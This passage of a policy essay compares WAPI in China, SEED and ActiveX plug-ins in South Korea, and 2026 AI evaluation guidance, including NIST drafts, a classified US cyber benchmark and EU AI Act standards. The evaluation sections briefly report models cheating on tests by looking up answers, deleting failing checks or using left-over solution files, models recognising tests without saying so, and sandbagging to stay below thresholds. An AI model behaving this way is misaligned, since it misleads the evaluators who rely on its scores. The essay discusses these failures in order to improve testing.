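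A longer key would not have fixed WEP, because the protocol combined the shared key with a 24-bit number that changed from packet to packet and was sent unencrypted. There are only about 16.8 million such numbers, so a busy network had to start reusing them after roughly five hours. An eavesdropper could then compare two packets encrypted with the same number to learn about their contents. In 2001 cryptographers showed that an eavesdropper who collected enough packets could work out the key itself.

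IEEE was working on 802.11i, a replacement for WEP based on AES, but it was running late. In August 2001, China's Ministry of Information Industry formed a group to write a Chinese standard, WAPI (WLAN Authentication and Privacy Infrastructure), and a first version was ready by the end of 2002. In WAPI, a laptop and the access point that connects it to the network each present a digital certificate, and a trusted server checks both. This lets the laptop tell a genuine access point from an impostor's, which WEP could not ensure. A block cipher called SMS4 then encrypts the data.

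WAPI uses elliptic curves for its certificates and encrypts data with SMS4, where 802.11i uses AES. Gao considers WAPI more advanced than AES because it uses elliptic curves, but that confuses two different functions. WAPI was a clear improvement on WEP, but outsiders couldn't judge whether it was as good as 802.11i because they weren't allowed to see SMS4.

### A ban with nothing to replace the banned products

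China published WAPI as a national standard in May 2003. On 26 November it announced a ban on making, importing or selling wireless equipment that didn't comply, starting on 1 December, then gave foreign companies until 1 June 2004. The government treated SMS4 as a state secret and shared it with only a few Chinese firms. Gao counts eleven, including Huawei and Lenovo, while iTnews' *China backs off WAPI deadline* gives 24. A foreign manufacturer had to reach a production agreement with one of these firms. Many of them were its competitors, and none had to offer it reasonable terms.

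American companies had been discussing the technical details with Chinese officials since the summer of 2003, according to *WAPI* (Rollins, 2004), a presentation for an industry group. By early 2004 the argument was about trade. Broadcom, the largest maker of wireless chips, feared it would have to reveal its designs, and Intel said it had no plans to sell chips that supported WAPI. In March the US Secretaries of State and Commerce and the Trade Representative wrote jointly to two Chinese vice premiers. Some members of Congress wanted a formal case at the WTO.

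China gave way at trade talks on 21 April. USTR, the American trade negotiator's office, recorded that China promised to suspend the mandate indefinitely, revise WAPI in light of comments from Chinese and foreign firms, and take part in international standards bodies. According to Gao, the United States promised in return to loosen some controls on high-tech exports.

The ban would probably have failed anyway. By April, Founder was the only Chinese computer maker with certified WAPI products, and two ministry officials said its access points were too expensive to produce and didn't work with existing Wi-Fi. When the ban began on 1 June, Chinese shops would have had almost no wireless equipment to sell legally. IEEE approved 802.11i later that month, so the best reason for a separate Chinese standard would have disappeared a few weeks into the ban.

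### The vote at ISO

China applied to ISO and IEC in July 2004. The United States refused visas to three of the five Chinese experts due to attend a meeting in Florida that November. The organisers of the next meeting, in Frankfurt, took WAPI off the agenda, and the Chinese delegation walked out. WAPI and 802.11i finally went to a fast-track ballot together. ISO/IEC's *Specifications for Enhanced Security* (2005), the WAPI draft, gives the voting period as 7 October 2005 to 7 March 2006.

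The IEEE 802.11 Working Group's *Proposed general comments for NB's on ISO/IEC JTC1 Fast Track ballot* (2006) contains objections to WAPI for other countries to submit with their votes. The group backed a competing proposal, and the document is careless in places. Its closing recommendation swaps the two proposals' document numbers. But it was right to object that nobody could assess the security of a standard with an undisclosed cipher, which was its main point. The WAPI draft also didn't require any particular public cipher, so two manufacturers could both follow it and build devices that couldn't communicate.

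The group's complaint about WEP was more debatable. Adopting WAPI would have deleted WEP from the international standard and made more than 200 million existing devices non-compliant. China replied, correctly, that keeping WEP would compromise security. IEEE proposed to mark WEP as obsolete and offer a software upgrade for old devices. This was kinder to the devices' owners and probably more likely to get them to change.

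By Gao's count, eight of 30 countries voted for WAPI and 24 of 31 for 802.11i. InformationWeek reported 22% and 86%, perhaps because it counted abstentions or members differently, but WAPI fell far short of two-thirds by either count. In their comments, some members objected to WAPI's closed development and secret algorithms, while others complained about intense lobbying by IEEE.

China declassified SMS4 in January 2006, according to the Linux Wireless wiki, only two months before the ballot closed. Publishing the cipher in 2003 would have removed the strongest objection, but WAPI would still have had to displace a competitor that, by IEEE's figures, was going into 275,000 new devices a day. China appealed without success, and Serbia's standards institute (ISS) lists the project, *ISO/IEC 8802-11:2005/DAmd 7*, as deleted on 16 April 2007.

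### WAPI survives in government offices

China had agreed to suspend the mandate for the general market, but it still promoted WAPI in other ways. In December 2005, three government bodies told public buyers to prioritize domestic wireless technology. China had made no WTO commitments on government purchasing, so the United States had few legal grounds to complain.

Mobile phone approvals gave China another way to promote WAPI. In a statement printed in the WTO's *Transitional Review Mechanism Pursuant to Section 18 of the Protocol* (2009), the United States said that China had never approved phones that could connect to Wi-Fi, so foreign makers had to disable the feature in phones sold there. In 2009 officials began to approve such phones, but only if they also supported WAPI. The officials acknowledged that no written rule required this. An unwritten rule is harder to challenge than a published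 one, and adding a second protocol was a small concession for a phone maker to make for access to the Chinese market.

China also took WAPI back to ISO in October 2009, this time as an alternative to IEEE's security rather than a replacement. IEEE 802, the committee above the Wi-Fi group, replied that China's evidence didn't support its claim of serious loopholes in current standards. A majority backed the proposal in January 2010 over American and British opposition, but WAPI as a whole did not become an international standard. ISO and IEC did accept WAPI's underlying authentication method, which the IEEE group had suggested in 2006 that China submit separately.

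WAPI is now optional for Chinese consumers and standard equipment in government, finance, energy and military use, according to IT之家's *全栈自主* (2026), a report on a laptop for government offices. The report gives total shipments of WAPI chips as more than 30 billion, or about 20 for every person in China. That figure includes every chip that can run WAPI, and most of them are probably in devices whose owners use ordinary Wi-Fi.

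### Chinese ciphers that other countries accepted

SMS4 did better than WAPI, the standard it was made for. The cipher was published separately in 2006, renamed SM4 in 2012 and adopted as a Chinese national standard in 2016, according to *The SM4 Block Cipher Algorithm And Its Modes Of Operations* (Tse and Wong, 2017). ISO/IEC (2021) then added it to the international standard for block ciphers, alongside AES, the Japanese cipher Camellia, and SEED. NICCS's *Introduction to the Next Generation Commercial Cryptographic Algorithms Program* lists international standards for several other Chinese algorithms, including ZUC, a cipher for mobile networks.

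Publication made this possible, because foreign cryptographers could attack the ciphers before their countries voted. It also helped that SM4 required much less of other countries than WAPI had, since the block cipher standard is a list of options and adding one doesn't make anyone's equipment obsolete.

China still favours these ciphers at home despite their international approval. ECIPE, a trade policy think tank, records an informal announcement in 2012 that 4G networks could use only domestic algorithms such as ZUC. RFC Editor's *ShangMi (SM) Cipher Suites for TLS 1.3*, a 2021 specification for using the Chinese algorithms in secure web connections, describes them as "becoming mandatory in China". Foreign companies therefore still have extra work, but they can now do it from a public document without handing their designs to a competitor.

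### How SEED became tied to one browser

For most of the 1990s the United States restricted exports of strong encryption. American companies sold browsers with 128-bit keys at home and shipped versions with 40-bit keys abroad. A machine as fast as the one that broke DES in 1998 could try every 40-bit key in about 12 seconds. Korean banks that wanted to offer online services needed stronger encryption, so the government's Korea Information Security Agency developed SEED, a cipher with a 128-bit key. Nobody has published a practical attack on the full cipher, and ISO and IEC included it in their block cipher standard in 2005, together with AES.

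Foreign browsers didn't support SEED, so the banks supplied it themselves through plug-ins. They mostly used ActiveX, a Microsoft technology that lets a web page install and run a program on the visitor's computer. A customer who opened the bank's page in Internet Explorer had to agree to install the plug-in. It then looked for the customer's certificate, usually a file on the hard disk or a memory stick, asked for the password, and signed and encrypted the transfer. Many banks required further plug-ins, such as a firewall and a program to stop others from recording keystrokes.

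The certificates came from the Digital Signature Act of 1999, which gave special legal standing to signatures backed by state-accredited companies. Financial regulators then made the certificates compulsory for online banking, and later for online card purchases of 300,000 won (about $300) or more.

In January 2000 the United States relaxed its export rules, and Koreans could soon get browsers with strong encryption built in, so the original reason for the plug-ins disappeared almost as soon as the banks began to use them. But the certificate rules stayed, and the banks had built their certificate software on ActiveX.

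ActiveX worked only in Internet Explorer on Windows, so people with a Mac or another browser generally couldn't use their bank's website. Nearly everyone in South Korea still browsed with Internet Explorer in the late 2000s, when Firefox had a large share in Europe. When Microsoft tightened security in Windows Vista in 2007, many of the banking plug-ins stopped working, and officials advised people to put off upgrading. Keechang Kim, a law professor, lost a lawsuit against an accredited certificate provider over its support for only Internet Explorer.

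The rules also made people less safe. Customers got used to installing whatever software a website required, a habit that criminals could exploit with fake banking pages. Malware could copy the certificate, which was an ordinary file, and record the password as the customer typed it. In 2020, hackers linked to North Korea broke into websites that used VeraPort, a program for installing required security software, and replaced the expected downloads with malware.

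SEED itself didn't cause these problems. Firefox added support for the cipher around 2009, but its users still couldn't log in to most Korean banks, because the websites required the plug-in and the certificate. If the government had chosen AES instead and kept the same rules, Koreans would have had the same trouble.

### Twenty years to remove the rules

In 2010 regulators agreed to allow other methods that were equally secure, but providers found it hard to get approval and most banks kept the certificates. Regulators dropped the rule for card purchases in 2014, after President Park Geun-hye complained that foreign fans of a Korean television drama couldn't buy the heroine's coat from Korean websites. They dropped the requirement for online banking in 2015. An amended Digital Signature Act ended the accredited certificates' special legal status in December 2020. By then many banks had replaced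 their ActiveX plug-ins with ordinary programs that customers had to download, so customers were still installing software on request after the law changed.

China suspended its general mandate before it took full effect, while South Korea kept its rules for years after they had stopped serving their purpose. The difference depended on who gained and lost from the rules, and had little to do with the quality of the ciphers. China's ban put at risk the sales of large foreign companies, whose governments could threaten a trade case. South Korea's rules mainly caused South Koreans small inconveniences, and Microsoft, the foreign company most affected, gained from them. Certificate providers and plug-in makers depended on the rules for business, and a bank that followed them could say it had done what the law required.

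Foreign pressure removed only the part of the Chinese policy that hurt exporters. It didn't make WAPI more open or stop officials from requiring it in phones. A country can't count on its trading partners to correct its bad criteria, particularly when the criteria harm only its own citizens.

South Korea could have avoided most of the damage by specifying how strong the encryption and the signature had to be and leaving the method to the banks. The banks could then have switched in 2000 to the encryption built into browsers without a change in the law. An AI law that names one domestic test and a few accredited testers would carry the same risk, because those testers would have a business reason to defend the test after leading models had saturated it.

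## AI evaluation guidance in 2026: a public US draft and a classified US benchmark

South Korea wrote one technology into its banking rules and spent about 20 years removing it. In January 2026 NIST took a much looser approach to AI, publishing a draft of a voluntary guide to testing models and asking the public for corrections. Four months later the President ordered the NSA and other agencies to build a classified test of how well AI models can hack.

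### From an American draft to international guidance

The draft guide, AI 800-2, came from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute. NIST's 30 January announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, invited comments until 31 March. The guide covers automated evaluations, in which software gives a model a fixed set of tasks and grades the answers without a person judging each one. NIST wrote it mainly for technical staff at organisations that test AI.

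By October 2026 the US government had renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Terrill (2026) reports in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* that the federal government now uses "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", although some experts find the term more aspirational than accurate. In recent American documents, "SI" therefore usually means AI.

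CAISI also belongs to an international network of AI institutes, founded in November 2024. The other members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore and Britain. China is not a member. The network met in San Diego in December 2025 and published a list of agreed points in February 2026. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says the agreement reflected much of CAISI's work, including AI 800-2. It also says CAISI takes part to promote practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence".

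In July the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed its first joint guidance, *Best Practice*. It builds "most notably" on AI 800-2, the US draft, and refers readers to that draft throughout for details. So a national draft became the basis of international guidance in about six months, whereas ISO allows 36 months by default to develop a standard. The network could move quickly because its guidance is not binding and covers only vocabulary and method, which countries find easier to agree on than thresholds.

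### What the guidance asks of an evaluator

The network wrote for third-party evaluators, meaning organisations that test models they did not build, and assumed that they would use existing tests. The work goes roughly like this:

1. Write down why you are testing and exactly which ability you want to measure, including what your definition leaves out.
2. Survey the existing benchmarks. Read some of the questions, and check whether leading models have saturated the test and whether the questions may have leaked.
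3. Decide whether software can grade the answers properly. If another AI model does the grading, compare its marks with human ones on a representative sample.
4. Adjust the instructions and settings on one part of the questions, and keep a separate part for the final result.
5. Start with small trial runs. Then run the whole test, keep complete logs, and record the versions of the model and the test.
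6. Read the logs for faults, and report how uncertain the score is.

The fourth step prevents evaluators from tuning the instructions on the same questions they use for the final score, which the network calls one of the most common and consequential mistakes. Wording that raises the score on those questions may not work as well on others. The guidance suggests exploring with two to five questions, tuning on 70 to 80% of the total, and holding back 20 to 30% for the final score.

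Scoring a model only on held-back questions makes the result less precise. Suppose a benchmark has 200 questions and the evaluator holds back 50. If the model answers half of those correctly, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 50), or about 7 percentage points, so its true score could plausibly lie between 36% and 64%. With all 200 questions, the range would be 43% to 57%. The network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and says that very large benchmarks don't need as large a share for tuning. With small ones, an evaluator has to choose between a precise score and one free of this bias. A companion report from NIST, AI 800-3, proposes a statistical model that often measures the uncertainty more precisely, and tests it on 22 leading AI models and three benchmarks.

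The sixth step covers faults that an average score hides. A model may look up the answers online, delete a check that its program fails, or find a solution file left in the test environment. It may also show signs of recognising the test. The guidance asks evaluators to report these signs, but warns that a model may recognise a test without saying so.

The guidance recommends recording who was running the model as well as its version, because different companies may run the same version in ways that noticeably change its abilities, for example by compressing its weights to save money. A government that approves a model after a test will have to decide whether the approval covers every company that offers the model.

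### Equal conditions or best performance

Suppose two models take a hacking test with identical instructions. The first solves 50% of the tasks and the second solves 20%, but the second often fails because it misunderstands the required format. With clearer instructions, it solves 65%. Using the same instructions for both models led the evaluator to misjudge which one is more dangerous.

The network resolves part of this problem by separating the grading, which should always be the same, from the conditions in which a model answers. Those conditions can differ if the evaluator wants to know what each model can do at its best, which the guidance calls capability elicitation. Varying the conditions is surely right for safety tests, because a criminal who gets a poor answer will also try other wording.

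But the score now depends on how hard the evaluator tried. Two institutes could both follow the guidance and get 40% and 65% for the same model because one had more time, skill or computing power. If the threshold were 50%, they would disagree about whether the model was dangerous. Under the guidance, evaluators should document each change and its effect, so a reader could find out why the scores differed. But the guidance sets no minimum level of effort, which any threshold shared between countries would need. British and German evaluators had a similar problem in the early 1990s, when they interpreted the same European criteria differently.

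Limited budgets make this harder. The network says it is still an open question what evaluators with few resources should do first. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises the French institute's advice to work out which results would change a decision, and to start with light tests to see whether there is anything to investigate. That is sensible, as long as evaluators remember that a light test may find nothing because they barely tuned it.

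### What the guidance leaves out

The network lists several kinds of test that its guidance does not cover. The main ones are these.

| Left out | What such a test measures |
|---|---|
| Agents | How well a model carries out long tasks with tools |
| Red-teaming | Whether an attacker can get past a model's safeguards |
| Propensities | How likely a model is to behave in a certain way |
| Human uplift | How much more people can do with a model than with, say, an internet search |
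| Expert assessment | Whether a model can do specialised work at a professional level |

These omissions include most of what a safety institute worries about. AISI had to pause its riskiest cyber tests because of what agents did. A quiz about viruses doesn't measure uplift, such as whether a novice could grow a virus with a model's help. The network started with automated tests because new evaluators will probably run those first, and it doesn't claim that they are sufficient.

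Some of the gaps are narrowing. AI 800-2 includes advice on agents, and the network refers its readers to that advice. The network's members plan to work on agents next. On 24 November, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced a draft on uplift, with comments open until 22 February 2027.

The guidance also doesn't cover how to build a new test or how to interpret the results. An evaluator who follows every step and gets a score of 65% can't tell from the guidance whether that score is dangerous. Each country has to decide that for itself, so although the ten members have agreed on how to measure, they haven't yet agreed on how to act on the results.

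### What happened to the comments

NIST had apparently not published a final version of AI 800-2 by early December 2026, and the network's guidance cites it as an "Initial Public Draft". It is therefore too early to say what the public comments changed.

CAISI said it did not plan to publish the comments on the draft, but some commenters have published their own. The *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), from civil rights and civil society groups, welcomed the draft and asked NIST to expand it. *NIST benchmark reliability*, a comment posted on a Princeton University website, objected that accuracy alone is too narrow a goal and urged NIST to make reliability a separate objective. The draft focuses on what models can do, though NIST noted in it that many of the practices also apply to other properties, such as robustness.

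NIST handled feedback on a draft better in 1993, when it and the NSA published a summary of the complaints about their draft Federal Criteria so everyone could see which ideas had support. A similar summary would be more useful now, because nine other members have built on the American draft. If NIST changes it substantially, they will need to know why before they decide whether to make the same changes.

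NIST still asks for comments on other drafts. In August it published *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a method for designing tests around an organisation's own needs, and said it might release the comments it receives.

### Joint tests and shared software

The network's members have also tested models together. In one earlier exercise, they gave two open models more than 6,000 translated prompts in ten languages, and both an AI grader and human reviewers marked the answers. The strength of the safeguards and the reliability of the AI grader both varied by language. A country that relies on another's English-language test may therefore be wrong about how safe a model is for its own citizens. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists the points the members agreed on in February, which include testing across languages and cultures.

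Britain and the United States have jointly tested AI models, at least once before a model's release, according to NIST's list of CAISI publications.

Shared software also helps institutes compare results. AISI's free program Inspect sends test questions to a model, handles errors and logs the answers, and it includes many public benchmarks. The network's guidance recommends such software and names Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot as examples. If a Canadian evaluator sends a Japanese colleague the code for a test, the colleague gets the exact instructions, settings and grading rule. A written standard would have to describe these in words, and people would argue about what the words meant, as manufacturers did over "named objects" in the Orange Book.

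Inspect may therefore do more to make results comparable than the guidance does. Nobody had to vote on it, and AISI can correct a fault as soon as someone reports one. But people may mostly run the tests that are easy to run. The guidance similarly notes that automated grading can lead evaluators towards abilities that a machine can score rather than the ones they care about.

### The classified benchmark

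The President signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June. It gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to develop a "classified benchmarking process" for the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models, and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director makes that determination after consulting several other officials. The order names NIST's director as someone to consult about the project in general, but not about this determination.

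The order also directed the agencies to design a voluntary framework for developers. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is working on is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. These partners, whom the developer and the government can choose together, receive the model before its public release. The order says that none of this authorises a compulsory licence for new models.

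The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes how the framework might miss dangerous models: major developers could decline to take part, the agencies could define covered models too narrowly, or 30 days could be too short. The time limit seems the most likely to matter, since evaluators need time to tune a test before they can trust a low score. Developers may find it harder to decline than the word "voluntary" suggests. The report says the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities.

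The White House said on 3 August that the framework was final. It did not release the document, name the measures or say when companies would start using the framework, according to Wang (2026) in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*. Constantin (2026) adds in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that officials would not say who had seen the text. The White House had still not released the framework on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

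The order classifies the benchmarking process but does not require the framework to be secret. The framework mainly describes how companies and agencies should deal with each other. A company that isn't yet in contact with the government can't read the terms it is supposed to accept voluntarily.

### What CAISI may still publish

In June the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the White House was reining in CAISI. On 26 June Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, wrote to two White House officials about reports that CAISI had been ordered to stop publishing its findings on the most advanced models. He asked them to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). Budd argued that open findings help other researchers, and said that CAISI had warned American businesses about security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

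The government doesn't appear to have published any rule on what CAISI may release, so its output since June is the best guide. NIST's list includes assessments of two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, which came out in June and August. It also includes advice on handling incidents during training and testing, the draft on uplift, and another joint project with AISI. So CAISI can still publish methods and its findings on Chinese models, but it is much less clear whether it can freely publish its findings on the leading American models.

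CAISI may be right about the weaknesses of Chinese models, but its reports will be less convincing in countries such as Brazil and Indonesia if it can report only on US companies' foreign competitors.

Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, said in October that three senior CAISI officials would transfer to the White House and report to the two officials Budd had written to. A White House official attributed the move to problems coordinating with the Commerce Department, which oversees NIST. The move may well make testing run more smoothly, but it also means that the people who evaluate models will work directly for people with a political interest in how the results look.

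### What secrecy protects

There are good reasons to keep a hacking test secret. Published tasks could leak into training data and inflate a model's score. A developer could also train its model to fail those tasks and so stay below the threshold. Even a general description of the test can affect the result, since Hsu and Arnesen found that telling an agent a test's purpose changed its behavior.

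Some of the tasks may be dangerous to publish. A realistic test might use an unpatched flaw in real software, and attackers could follow a detailed report of how a model exploited it. According to UK AISI's summary of its advice, the Canadian institute recommends "selective disclosure", meaning that evaluators should explain what they tested and how, but withhold sensitive data on cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, as well as what they have learned about getting past safeguards.

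This principle justifies hiding the tasks and the detailed logs, but not everything else. The NSA could say how many tasks the test has, how many attempts a model gets, which tools it may use and how old the tasks are without helping anyone cheat. The exact threshold is a harder case, because publishing it would help a developer who wanted to stay just below it but would also let Congress and the public judge whether the government was accepting too much risk.

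The network's members had agreed in February that evaluations should be transparent and, in principle, repeatable. The classified US benchmark doesn't quite contradict this, because the members left open how much to share about dangerous capabilities, so their agreement settles little about the most important tests.

### What secrecy costs

The first drawback of a classified benchmark is that its mistakes are harder to find. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the NSA both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it, and that no outside experts can catch errors. Even public comments on four drafts didn't reveal all the flaws in the Orange Book. The NSA can revise its benchmark as quickly as it likes, which is an advantage over any published standard. But if it doesn't notice that the test is saturated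 or omits an important type of attack, no outsider can point it out.

The NSA also has some reason to set the threshold low if it wants early access to the best hacking models. The Congressional Research Service expects agencies to use the 30 days to probe models for both offensive and defensive uses. There is no evidence that the NSA has set the threshold low for this reason, but after Dual_EC_DRBG other countries won't assume that it hasn't.

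The Federation proposes bringing in federally funded research centres to assess the tests. Its candidates include MITRE, whose staff wrote the forerunner of the Orange Book. These centres have cleared staff and secure buildings, and they don't depend on AI developers for money. The government would still make the final decision. It is a good proposal, and it would cost little compared with the harm from a mistake about a dangerous model. But the centres depend on the government for their work, so they would be better at finding technical errors than at challenging the NSA's threshold. The Federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners. That should be easy, since listing the qualifications a partner such as a power company needs reveals nothing about the tests.

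Secrecy also keeps most foreign governments from recognizing the benchmark's results. Suppose Japan's government has to decide whether its electricity companies may use a new American model. For a firewall certified under the Common Criteria, it could read what an American laboratory had tested and accept the certificate. With the classified benchmark, it might learn that the NSA considers the model covered, but not what the model did in testing or how close it came to the threshold. Close allies may see more in private. Other governments will have to run their own tests, and developers will face the repeated testing that mutual recognition was supposed to end.

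A secret test can also leak. The Congressional Research Service warns that collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems makes those systems a target. If someone stole the benchmark and the government did not disclose the theft, others would keep trusting results that were no longer reliable.

### Blind tests as a middle way

In late July NIST launched AI Technology Evaluation, a programme that tests models on data they have not seen. Kelley (2026) reported in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* that NIST would use exclusive data to grade models in selected areas. The first phase covers quantum science, genomics and public safety, according to Bennet (2026) in *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance*. It starts with models that handle both images and text (PYMNTS, *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*).

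In a blind test, the tester can publish the subject, the rules and the scores, but keeps the questions secret because publishing the questions would ruin the test. The first subjects in NIST's programme are not dangerous capabilities, so the programme doesn't yet show whether blind testing would work for a safety threshold.

CAISI has tried something similar in a more sensitive field. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a set of 600 questions that CAISI developed with the company Scale AI. They test chemistry knowledge that people could use for good or harm, such as how to synthesise a compound. Experts chose the questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them. Scale kept the questions private and tested about 30 leading models on them. The models typically got about half right, and the best got about 67%.

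Scale also found that models usually answered even when they had identified a risk of misuse. The researchers expected more refusals when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern. Developers and other researchers can dispute this result and try to reproduce it with their own questions, which they couldn't do if it were classified. They still have to trust Scale about the quality of the 600 questions, and Scale has a commercial reason to present this test as a success because it hopes to build more for the government.

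Blind tests can become less useful with reuse, because a developer that runs the model on its own computers can record the questions. The tester therefore has to run the models itself or keep writing new questions, and good questions are expensive to write. Evaluators also can't compare this year's scores with last year's unless some of the questions stay the same.

The NSA could adapt this approach to its hacking test. It could publish the rules and a version number, keep the current tasks secret, and release old tasks once it had replaced them and software makers had fixed any real flaws the tasks contained. Outsiders would then find mistakes, though a year or two late, and a foreign government could use the old tasks to judge how far to trust the new ones. Some tasks would probably have to stay secret for much longer, because a method of attack can remain useful after one flaw is fixed.

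## AI criteria written into law: the European Union, China and California

The American framework for testing AI models is officially voluntary, but the European Union, China and California have tied legal duties to safety criteria that are still changing. The EU wrote general duties into law and left the details to standards bodies. China fixed a testing method but lets the test questions change. California requires each large developer to write and publish its own criteria.

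### Europe's duties came before its standards

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets general duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or AI that performs a safety function in a medical device. For instance, a company must make its system accurate and robust enough, but the Act sets no maximum error rate for hiring software and no test for measuring errors. The legislators left such details to harmonised standards. A company that follows those standards is legally presumed to comply with the requirements they cover.

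In May 2023, more than a year before the Act became law, the European Commission asked two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write the standards by April 2025. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, records that they missed this deadline and a later one. The note gives the later deadline as August 2025, but slides from the Council of the European Union give August 2026. The Council's date is more plausible, because the Commission did not revise its request until mid-2025 and is unlikely to have allowed only two months for work that was already late.

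Adam Leon Smith's *What happened* attributes the delay to the complexity of the standards, the limited resources of the organisations writing them, and the need for consensus in one of Europe's largest and most diverse standards committees. Some of the Act's requirements also had no counterpart in existing international work. ISO had similar trouble with computer security in the early 1990s, until national agencies gave it drafts.

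In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC shortened their procedure. National members normally vote on a draft twice, at the enquiry stage and in a formal vote. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that they would skip the formal vote if the enquiry went well. The committee would save any comments for the next version and start work on it as soon as the first was published. This was a reasonable trade because, although companies may have to build to a text with known faults, the committee has promised to fix them. The Orange Book's managers also knew their criteria were flawed, but they refused to revise them.

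According to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology rules, CEN and CENELEC adopted the first standard, EN 18286, on 12 July 2026, and it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October. Between those dates, the European Commission had to check that the standard accurately reflected the law, a step described in its *General FAQ*. The whole process took almost three and a half years from the first request.

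Like ISO/IEC 42001, EN 18286 covers how a company organises its work and doesn't limit how often a hiring program may be wrong. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says "This standard changes everything," which is hard to believe of a standard for quality management systems. The other standards were still in development in October 2026.

Outsiders have also found it hard to follow the work. In November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make it more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). She has a good case, since these committees are filling in the details of a law that applies in 27 countries.

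### The high-risk duties move to 2027 and 2028

Most of the high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. It is dated 8 July and came into force on 27 July, six days before the deadline. For uses that the Act lists as high-risk in themselves, such as hiring, the duties now start on 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. For AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, they start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

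The legislators gave two reasons for the delay: the standards were late, and member states had been slow to set up the authorities and assessment arrangements that the Act needs. The original date might therefore have been postponed even if the standards had been ready on time.

The postponement was broader than it needed to be. A harmonised standard for quality management has been available since October 2026, but the Act won't require any company to have a quality management system until December 2027. The EU could have introduced each duty a fixed time after its standard appeared. Companies would have faced a more complicated calendar, but the public would have got some of the protection sooner.

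The new dates apply whether or not the standards are ready. Everyone can plan around them, but the EU could again reach a deadline without finished standards in late 2027. The Omnibus also adds to the standards work by requiring the Commission to request further standards that cover the AI Act and existing product laws together. If standards are missing, the Commission can adopt its own "common specifications" instead, but the legislators listed these among the things that were late.

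Products already on sale are exempt until their design changes significantly. For example, a company that first sells a hiring program in November 2027 may keep selling it after the December deadline without meeting the new requirements.

Making companies withdraw every existing product overnight would be unfair, but this rule rewards a company for launching a program just before the deadline and then leaving it unchanged, even if retraining would make it fairer to applicants. FIPS 140 created a similar problem, because an agency that patched its encryption software lost the benefit of the certificate.

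### A code of practice for general-purpose models

Separate duties have applied to general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, since August 2025. Developers whose models pose "systemic risk" must evaluate them. As of October 2026, the Commission had not asked for harmonised standards on this. It relies instead on a Code of Practice, published in July 2025, less than a year after the Act came into force.

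The Code was quicker to produce partly because it carries less legal weight. A developer can use it to show compliance but gets no presumption of conformity, so the Commission can more easily disagree. A developer that prefers another method must show that it is adequate. The Omnibus further simplified the procedure for codes by removing the Commission's power to approve one through a formal implementing act. The Commission now only publishes its assessment of whether the code is adequate. This gives developers less certainty, which seems a reasonable trade-off for criteria that can be updated as models change.

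The Code doesn't prescribe a particular test of, say, hacking ability. It requires evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024), in *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce*, a RAND working paper from before the Code was finished, proposed the same three properties and defined them:

- **Internal validity** means that the result is true of the test setting and doesn't come from a flaw in the method. Merely rephrasing the questions can change a model's score substantially. Even with identical wording, one science test gave noticeably different results over ten runs.
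- **External validity** means that the result is a good guide to what happens outside the test. Meta tested whether its Llama 3 model would comply with harmful requests, but not what it would do once someone had removed its safeguards, which is cheap to do with a little extra training.
- **Reproducibility** means that someone who repeats the evaluation with the same data, code and conditions gets consistent results.

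A benchmark can become saturated within months, but these three properties will still matter in ten years, so it makes sense to fix them in the Code and leave the choice of tests open. But they are vague enough that a developer could claim a fairly weak evaluation has them. Paskov and colleagues wanted a task force of independent researchers to write more detailed standards and keep them up to date, because they thought rigid standards could do harm. They also proposed a fourth property, portability, meaning that other organisations can easily run the same test on their own equipment. That would make a developer's claims much easier to check.

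They suggested placing the task force within the Act's Scientific Panel or its Advisory Forum. Both bodies now exist but are new. The Forum held its second meeting in November 2026, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

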